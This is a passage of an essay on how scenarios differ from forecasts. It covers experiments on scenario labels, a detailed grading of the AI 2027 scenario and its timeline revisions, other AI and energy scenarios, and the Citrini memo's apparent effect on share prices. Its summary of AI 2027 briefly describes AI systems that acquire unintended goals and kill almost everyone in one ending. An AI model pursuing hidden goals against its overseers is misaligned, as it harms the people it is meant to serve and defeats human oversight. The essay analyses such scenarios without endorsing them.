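*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that comes fairly close to testing the effect of the label "scenario". Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, with a computer tool that presented the uncertain future as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those given scenarios more often chose a strategy that worked reasonably well across the range of uncertainty, apparently because they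 paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is good news for developers, since it suggests that people treat scenarios and forecasts differently when they make a decision. But Gong and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a decision, so their experiment doesn't show what effect a disclaimer has when it appears a few pages away from a table of projections.

More recent work also suggests that labels can matter. In the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, "plausible" and "probable" produced much the same extreme values, but a third group gave "surprising" values. In that group, the gap between people's high and low values for the median British house price a year ahead averaged about £193,000, compared with about £91,000 for "plausible" values and £76,000 for "probable" ones.

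One word roughly doubled the range. The wider range wasn't necessarily more accurate, since people asked for a surprising number will try to give one.

Millard (2026), in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, recommends publishing scenarios around a central forecast. Millard argues that stories explain particular risks better than a fan chart, whose widening bands show a forecast's general uncertainty, and that the two are useful for different purposes. Readers would have less reason to guess which scenario is the forecast, because the forecast would be published alongside the scenarios. The IEA could do this for renewables, which it already forecasts, but for the *Outlook* as a whole it would have to make the judgement it now leaves to readers.

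To test disclaimers directly, researchers could give two groups the same projections of oil demand, with the IEA's warning in only one version, and ask how likely demand is to fall outside the published range. If both groups gave the same answers, the warning would not have changed how people understood the numbers, even if they could repeat it correctly.

### From students to ministers and investors

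Ministers and investors differ from these students in knowledge, stakes and the help they can get. Knowledge alone probably doesn't protect them from such errors, since professional analysts made the error about diplomatic relations and mechanics overlooked car faults that had been left out.

Having money at stake may not stop investors from judging a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one it contains. Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could choose the sequence red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with an extra green at the start, and would win $25 if their choice appeared. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely to appear. But 65% of those who played for real money chose it, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

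Ministers and large investors, however, rarely decide alone. They have advisers who can question a scenario's assumptions and rivals who prefer a different scenario. These people could correct the mistakes that individuals make in experiments, or reinforce them if everyone has read the same report.

The sales experiment needs the most caution because demand varied randomly around a constant level, so treating the latest movement as a trend was always wrong. Solar power was in fact growing, and someone who trusted recent growth and ignored the scenarios in which it levelled off would have predicted it better than someone who gave continued growth and levelling off equal weight. Choosing the scenario that fits recent events, which resembles how the Swiss executives judged credibility, can therefore help or harm depending on whether those events continue.

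There is some evidence that scenarios can improve long-term decisions without improving forecasts. In the last of the freight workshops, at a US federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in ports, border crossings and other infrastructure. They chose the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, 65% of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. As in the fishery experiment, scenarios seem to have encouraged people to prepare for more than one future.

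But there was no comparison group, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each option was, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The experts also didn't have to answer for their recommendations, whereas a minister who keeps the options open may have to explain to voters why work on the port hasn't started.

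## How the dispute applies to AI scenarios

Ministers and investors can also choose from many scenarios for artificial intelligence. Several cover only the next few years, so events can test them much sooner than an energy scenario for 2050. The best-known one is also unusual because it was meant largely as a forecast.

### A scenario its authors believed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. During 2027 these systems take over programming, then research, and then surpass people at every cognitive task. China steals one of them early that year, which tightens the race. OpenBrain then finds signs that its AIs have goals nobody intended, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In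 the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design that works.

The project's summary, which Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like". Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave a more qualified account in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. On the biggest questions, such as how governments would react and whether the AIs would have the wrong goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely, but they knew that many details were improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AIs' particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

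*AI 2027* is a forecast, which claims more than any of the five kinds of claim that a scenario set usually involves, but it makes some of those claims too. Its ending in which people survive is a claim about feasibility. Lifland said the team had tried to write a version in which people got much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. Their failure is weak evidence that no such route exists, since it depends on what a few writers could imagine, but people learn this kind of thing only by trying to write the story.

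The scenario was also meant to be useful. Lifland said a concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. The experiments on detailed stories suggest such a story will also feel more probable than it is.

### The most likely year and the median

When the team began writing in early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median forecast of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by then. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team kept 2027 in the story because changing the date would have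 taken a lot of work, and they still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

| Invented forecast | Chance of arriving in this period | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
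| Later or never | 48% | – |

The forecaster thinks no year is more likely than 2027 for the arrival of AGI, but their median is 2029, and they see a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. If they write a story set in 2027 and its timeline turns out to be too fast, that is the outcome they expected.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* thinking of it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. This means that about four out of five possible futures would be slower. Most people understand a "best guess" quite differently, and a reader who saw only the summary could hardly have known that the scenario was meant this way.

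Some journalists compared the AI Futures Project's old most likely year with newer dates of another kind, including medians. In January 2026 the project complained about several of these articles, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". It admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the delay look about a year longer than it was.

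### Why a long story almost always misses

A story like this can get many things wrong besides the date. Suppose a scenario has twenty independent steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even if each step had a 95% chance, the chance of all twenty coming true would be only about 36%.

The steps in *AI 2027* aren't independent. Faster progress would make several of them more likely at once, and China can steal a system from OpenBrain only if OpenBrain has built it. This dependence can raise the probability of the whole story well above 1%, but the story could still easily turn out wrong. Its authors already believed that some details would be false, so a critic who finds one hasn't contradicted them.

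Counting the misses is more informative. If an author gives each of twenty independent steps an 80% chance, about sixteen should come true. If those odds were right, twelve or fewer would come true only about 3% of the time, so that result would suggest the author was overconfident.

Lifland explained why a story that picks the most likely event at every point is too calm to be a typical future. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a story made up of best guesses contains no extraordinary events. But over two years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

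Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events. But adding more gives critics "more ammo", because each one is very unlikely to happen as described.

### Grading the first year

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives measurable predictions a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

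The value of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a rough example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so by this simple measure its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

Overall, the project put the multiplier at roughly 0.65. Some measures lagged much more than others:

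- On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.
- Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run.
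- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had since decided that they had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

The figure of 0.65 depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and weighting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The project averaged over categories instead, because it considers computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI systems can do. It is somewhat reassuring that the project chose the less flattering number when grading its own work.

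For one measure, it was unclear what the scenario had predicted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027*-speed run of the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the project had originally published, which contained an error. The first figure is the right one for judging the model, and the second for judging how well the graph served people who relied on it.

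The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. One reader commented that it had models "frequently updated" without ever defining "frequently". The project judged most of the descriptions to be on pace, including that of AI agents as impressive but unreliable and not widely used. It conceded that the description of how companies train their models was an easy prediction, since it was already true in April 2025. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, but the project put the real lead among the top American companies at two months at most.

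The project also used the multiplier to revise the dates. In the scenario, AI begins to take over AI research at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the 21 months become 32, which moves the takeover's start to the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027 in the scenario, moves to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

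This calculation assumes that events are following the story at a different speed. That is reasonable for revenue, which can be two-thirds of the way to a target, but not for political decisions. In the story, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. By August 2026 there was no sign of this, and the AI Futures Project (2026) called that part of the scenario "more of a miss". China might still do it in 2027, but the progress of companies' revenue towards a forecast doesn't show how close a government is to nationalising their industry.

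### How the verdict turned

At the beginning of 2026, the obvious conclusion was that the timeline in *AI 2027* had been too fast. Events were running behind the scenario, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts to later years several times. Lifland's median for AGI had gone from 2031 to 2035.

The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress relative to the scenario's from 0.65 to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of that increase may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly.

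The largest revision followed a report by METR in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

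The scenario's multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026 seems higher because it covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. If the other half, growth in computing power, continues at its normal rate, overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast.

AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario's schedule in February and still far behind the other measures in August, but three months later it was ahead of schedule. This measure probably matters most for what happens next in the scenario, where AI that improves AI research drives everything else.

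Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They give AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people and the views of the many who remain sceptical.

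It was too early to declare *AI 2027* refuted in January, and it would be too early to declare it confirmed in November, because its most important events are set in 2027 and later. Its authors wrote that the scenario was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because that part mostly extended existing trends. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction.

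The authors' own model did worse than the scenario in one respect. Its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied for November. In August, Kokotajlo had been struck that three methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive gave almost the same answer, and had become slightly more confident. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all three methods fed into the same model and Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for each.

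A cruder method was to assume that events would keep following *AI 2027* at 75% of its speed, which put the arrival of an automated coder in mid-2027. That result looks close to what the authors came to believe in November, but in August Kokotajlo moved the forecast forward by only one month because of it.

The forecasts have also become projections with a stated condition, like the IEA's. The project used to leave it unclear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but since August the dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments pause AI development in 2027, the authors can fairly say that their condition was not met. They call for such a pause in the same post that gives the new dates. Like the economist who warns of a wheat glut, they might prevent what they describe, and nobody could then check whether they had been right.

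### Scenarios that disclaim prediction

Most other AI scenarios resemble the energy scenarios more closely. In Shell's Surge scenario, AI raises productivity and leads to strong economic growth, which increases the demand for energy. Shell includes its usual notice that its scenarios are not predictions, but the press has reported the results as what "Shell has predicted".

Shell mainly claims that Surge could happen and that thinking about it is useful. Economic growth is easy to measure, but AI's contribution to it is not, because nobody can observe how fast the same economy would have grown without AI. If growth is high in 2035 because of cheap energy or a larger workforce, the numbers in Surge may look right even though its explanation is wrong. Shell's scenarios run for decades, so events up to the end of 2026 are almost no evidence for or against them.

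The IEA's *Energy and AI* report, also from April 2025, is easier to test because it deals with one measurable quantity, data centres' electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. In the report's Base Case, this rises to about 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,200 TWh in 2035. Three other cases assume different conditions. In two of them, consumption in 2035 exceeds 1,700 TWh if AI spreads faster and is about 700 TWh if it meets obstacles.

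The IEA presents the extra cases as a way to explore uncertainty and gives none of them a probability. But "Base Case" sounds like the expected one, just as "medium" does in the new climate scenarios. Readers may also take the cases together as a range, and 700 to 1,700 TWh is wide enough to be a serious attempt to cover what might happen.

It is too early to say whether the attempt has succeeded. If data centres' consumption grew at a constant rate in each case, it would be about 456 TWh in 2026 in the lowest case and 536 TWh in the highest. That gap of 80 TWh is small given that many operators don't publish their consumption and analysts have to estimate much of the total. By 2035 the gap is about 1,000 TWh, which will make the cases much easier to tell apart.

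The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science have written AI scenarios to help government officials prepare for several possibilities and check whether a policy would work in all of them. In the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The five British scenarios, from around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, range from highly capable and unpredictable systems to AI that falls short of expectations.

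METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled at one leading company best fits the OECD's accelerating scenario. The OECD's scenarios therefore cover events so far, but they could hardly have failed to, because progress must either stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The OECD deserves little credit for this, just as a forecaster deserves little for giving a very wide numerical range. A harder test would be whether the OECD correctly described the consequences of acceleration.

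The British scenarios combine several uncertainties, including how capable AI is, who controls it and how countries cooperate. This makes them more detailed, but they describe most of these conditions in words rather than numbers, so two officials could easily disagree about which scenario had come true. With several years left until 2030, even the scenario in which AI disappoints is still possible, although it looks much less likely than it did in 2023.

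CFG, a European think tank that has also written AI scenarios for policymakers, began by listing 25 factors that could shape AI's development, a step it compares to the methods behind Shell's scenarios and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and AI changed so quickly in those months that CFG had to keep revising the scenarios before publishing them. But it stated its cutoff date for new events, so readers can judge the scenarios by what people knew at the time.

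### Did a scenario move the stock market?

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers buy less, which pushes other companies to lay off staff and buy AI too. Software companies default on their loans first, and then even reliable borrowers struggle to pay their mortgages.

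The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its sole purpose is to model a possibility that few people have explored. The writers hope to leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. They present the scenario as possible and useful, but don't claim that it is likely. They do make one prediction at the end, though. They are certain that some of the events won't happen and "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate".

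The next day, shares in several companies named in the memo fell. American Express lost 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and the investment firm KKR 8.9%, according to CNN figures quoted in *More takes on Citrini* (2026). Bloomberg wrote in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the week's market dip might have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

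"Partly" matters because a lot else happened that day. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, reported for the Associated Press that the S&P 500 fell 1%. Choe attributed the day's losses to higher tariffs and general worries about AI, and didn't mention Citrini. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% amid concern about a new Anthropic tool that looks for weaknesses in software. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, connected IBM's fall to another Anthropic announcement, but thought Citrini's memo had apparently set off the wider fears about AI. It noted that the memo's three most exposed sectors, payments, software and private credit, had all fallen sharply.

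The evidence that Citrini's memo moved share prices is strongest for the companies it named. American Express fell over 6 percentage points more than the market, and tariffs are unlikely to explain the difference. Investors may already have been selling such shares, as they had been selling software shares for weeks. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the memo left out. But the timing of the falls and the companies affected make it very probable that the memo moved some share prices. Its effect on the whole index is much less certain.

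This is the clearest case in the dispute of a scenario with a disclaimer affecting behaviour, but investors didn't necessarily take the scenario for a forecast. Suppose a share is worth $100 in an ordinary future and $40 in Citrini's crisis. If investors had given the crisis no chance and now give it 10%, they still consider it unlikely, but the share should fall 6%, to $94. American Express lost roughly that much beyond the market's fall.

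However, ten percentage points is a lot for a story with almost no new facts. Some people may have sold because they expected others to sell, which they could do without any opinion about 2028. Investors who believed the whole memo also had reason to wait before selling, because in it the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October 2026, about 17% higher than on the day of the fall.

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the memo with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which also came with announcements that it was fiction. The comparison slightly overstates the memo's influence, since historians have argued that newspapers exaggerated the 1938 panic. The cases also differ because radio listeners had to think the invasion was real to be frightened, while an investor can sensibly sell because of something that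 will probably never happen.

PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* reports that James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, said he had not expected such a reaction. That may well be true, but the memo named real companies and gave them invented results in the style of Bloomberg headlines. In one, Mastercard reports that purchases are growing more slowly as AI agents look for lower prices. A firm that writes for investors could have foreseen that some of them would act on the memo.

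Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded within days with a report that, according to Fortune (2026), "swiftly dismantled" the story using current economic data. Such data can show that the crisis hadn't started, which the memo also said. They can also make the memo's mechanism more or less plausible. If companies were already using a lot of AI and still hiring, for example, that would count against the idea that AI mainly leads to dismissals. But data from February 2026 can't refute a claim about what would happen if AI became much better by 2027.

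### What the exercises can be held to

The memo contains many dates and numbers, so it is easier to check than the British scenarios, although neither is presented as a forecast. This comparison shows that how measurable a scenario is doesn't depend on how likely its authors think it is.

| Exercise | What it mainly claims | Can one measure its conditions or results? | Events up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
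| *AI 2027* | A forecast, plus feasibility and usefulness | Many of them | Close on technology, wrong about China, too early for the main events |
| Shell's Surge | Possibility and usefulness | Growth yes, AI's share of it no | Too early |
| IEA data-centre cases | Conditional results and some coverage | Yes, with gaps in the data | Too early to separate the cases |
| OECD futures | Possibility, coverage and usefulness | Pace of progress, roughly | Covered, almost by definition |
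| UK futures | Possibility and usefulness | Mostly not | Compatible with several of them |
| Citrini's memo | Possibility and usefulness | Many of them | Crisis not due until 2027–28 |

Some of the markers in Citrini's memo are dated autumn 2026, such as American job openings dropping below 5.5 million in October. Even if one of these came true, it would be weak evidence for the rest of the story, because job openings, for example, can fall for many reasons. The memo's distinctive claim is that AI spending keeps rising while consumers cut back, so nothing stops the spiral. Evidence for that claim would have to show both happening together, with office workers losing jobs faster than others.

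*AI 2027* is the most ambitious of the six, but its two endings cover too narrow a range of futures. They follow the same path until autumn 2027, then differ in how people respond to danger. Neither shows a future in which progress takes until 2035, which was Lifland's median only a few months after publication. The authors included the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. But both endings agree on timing, so they didn't help readers who wanted to know how soon AGI might come.

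To draw in other views, the project offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast. It also invited critics to bet against it. A set of scenarios that grows out of such disagreements might vary more than one written by a single team around a single model.

### Should scenarios be easy to grade?

*AI 2027* is a good argument for writing scenarios that people can grade. Within a year, the project's team could tell that progress was slower than its numbers had predicted, and by how much. The team could also see which parts were wrong for reasons other than speed, such as the nationalisation of Chinese AI. Critics had specific claims to dispute. Nobody can grade or dispute a scenario in this way if it states only that AI may become very capable and governments may respond in various ways.

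Grading also discourages authors from reinterpreting their predictions. In August 2026, the project's biggest numerical error concerned how important the public thinks AI is. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, and the authors wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but because they had named the survey in advance, everyone could see that they questioned it only after it contradicted their prediction.

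But grading may push authors towards safe, narrow stories, and Lifland's remark about giving critics ammunition shows that they feel this pressure. An author who wants a high score can fill a scenario with things that are already true, extend a few steady trends and leave out wars, scandals and sudden discoveries. Such a scenario would look accurate for a year or two and then fail when conditions change, which was Wack's complaint about forecasts.

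The pressure can't be overwhelming, since *AI 2027* tells a story in which AI kills almost everyone. It also comes partly from a crude way of grading that treats every event in a story as a firm prediction. Suppose an author thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. If the story includes it without a probability, the author should expect it to be marked wrong nine times out of ten. If the author can write "10%" next to it, a grader can use a common method that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty would then be 0.09, compared with 0.90 for saying the event will certainly happen and 0.10 for saying it certainly won't.

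Honest authors therefore get the best score and have no reason to hide an odd possibility, but they score only 0.01 better than if they had left the event out. The score barely reflects whether an author thought of a rare disaster, although that might be the most valuable part of the scenario for a bank or a finance ministry. Citrini's memo would gain almost nothing from such a score even if it had alerted lenders to a real weakness in their loans. Finding out whether it did would require looking at what the lenders changed after reading it.
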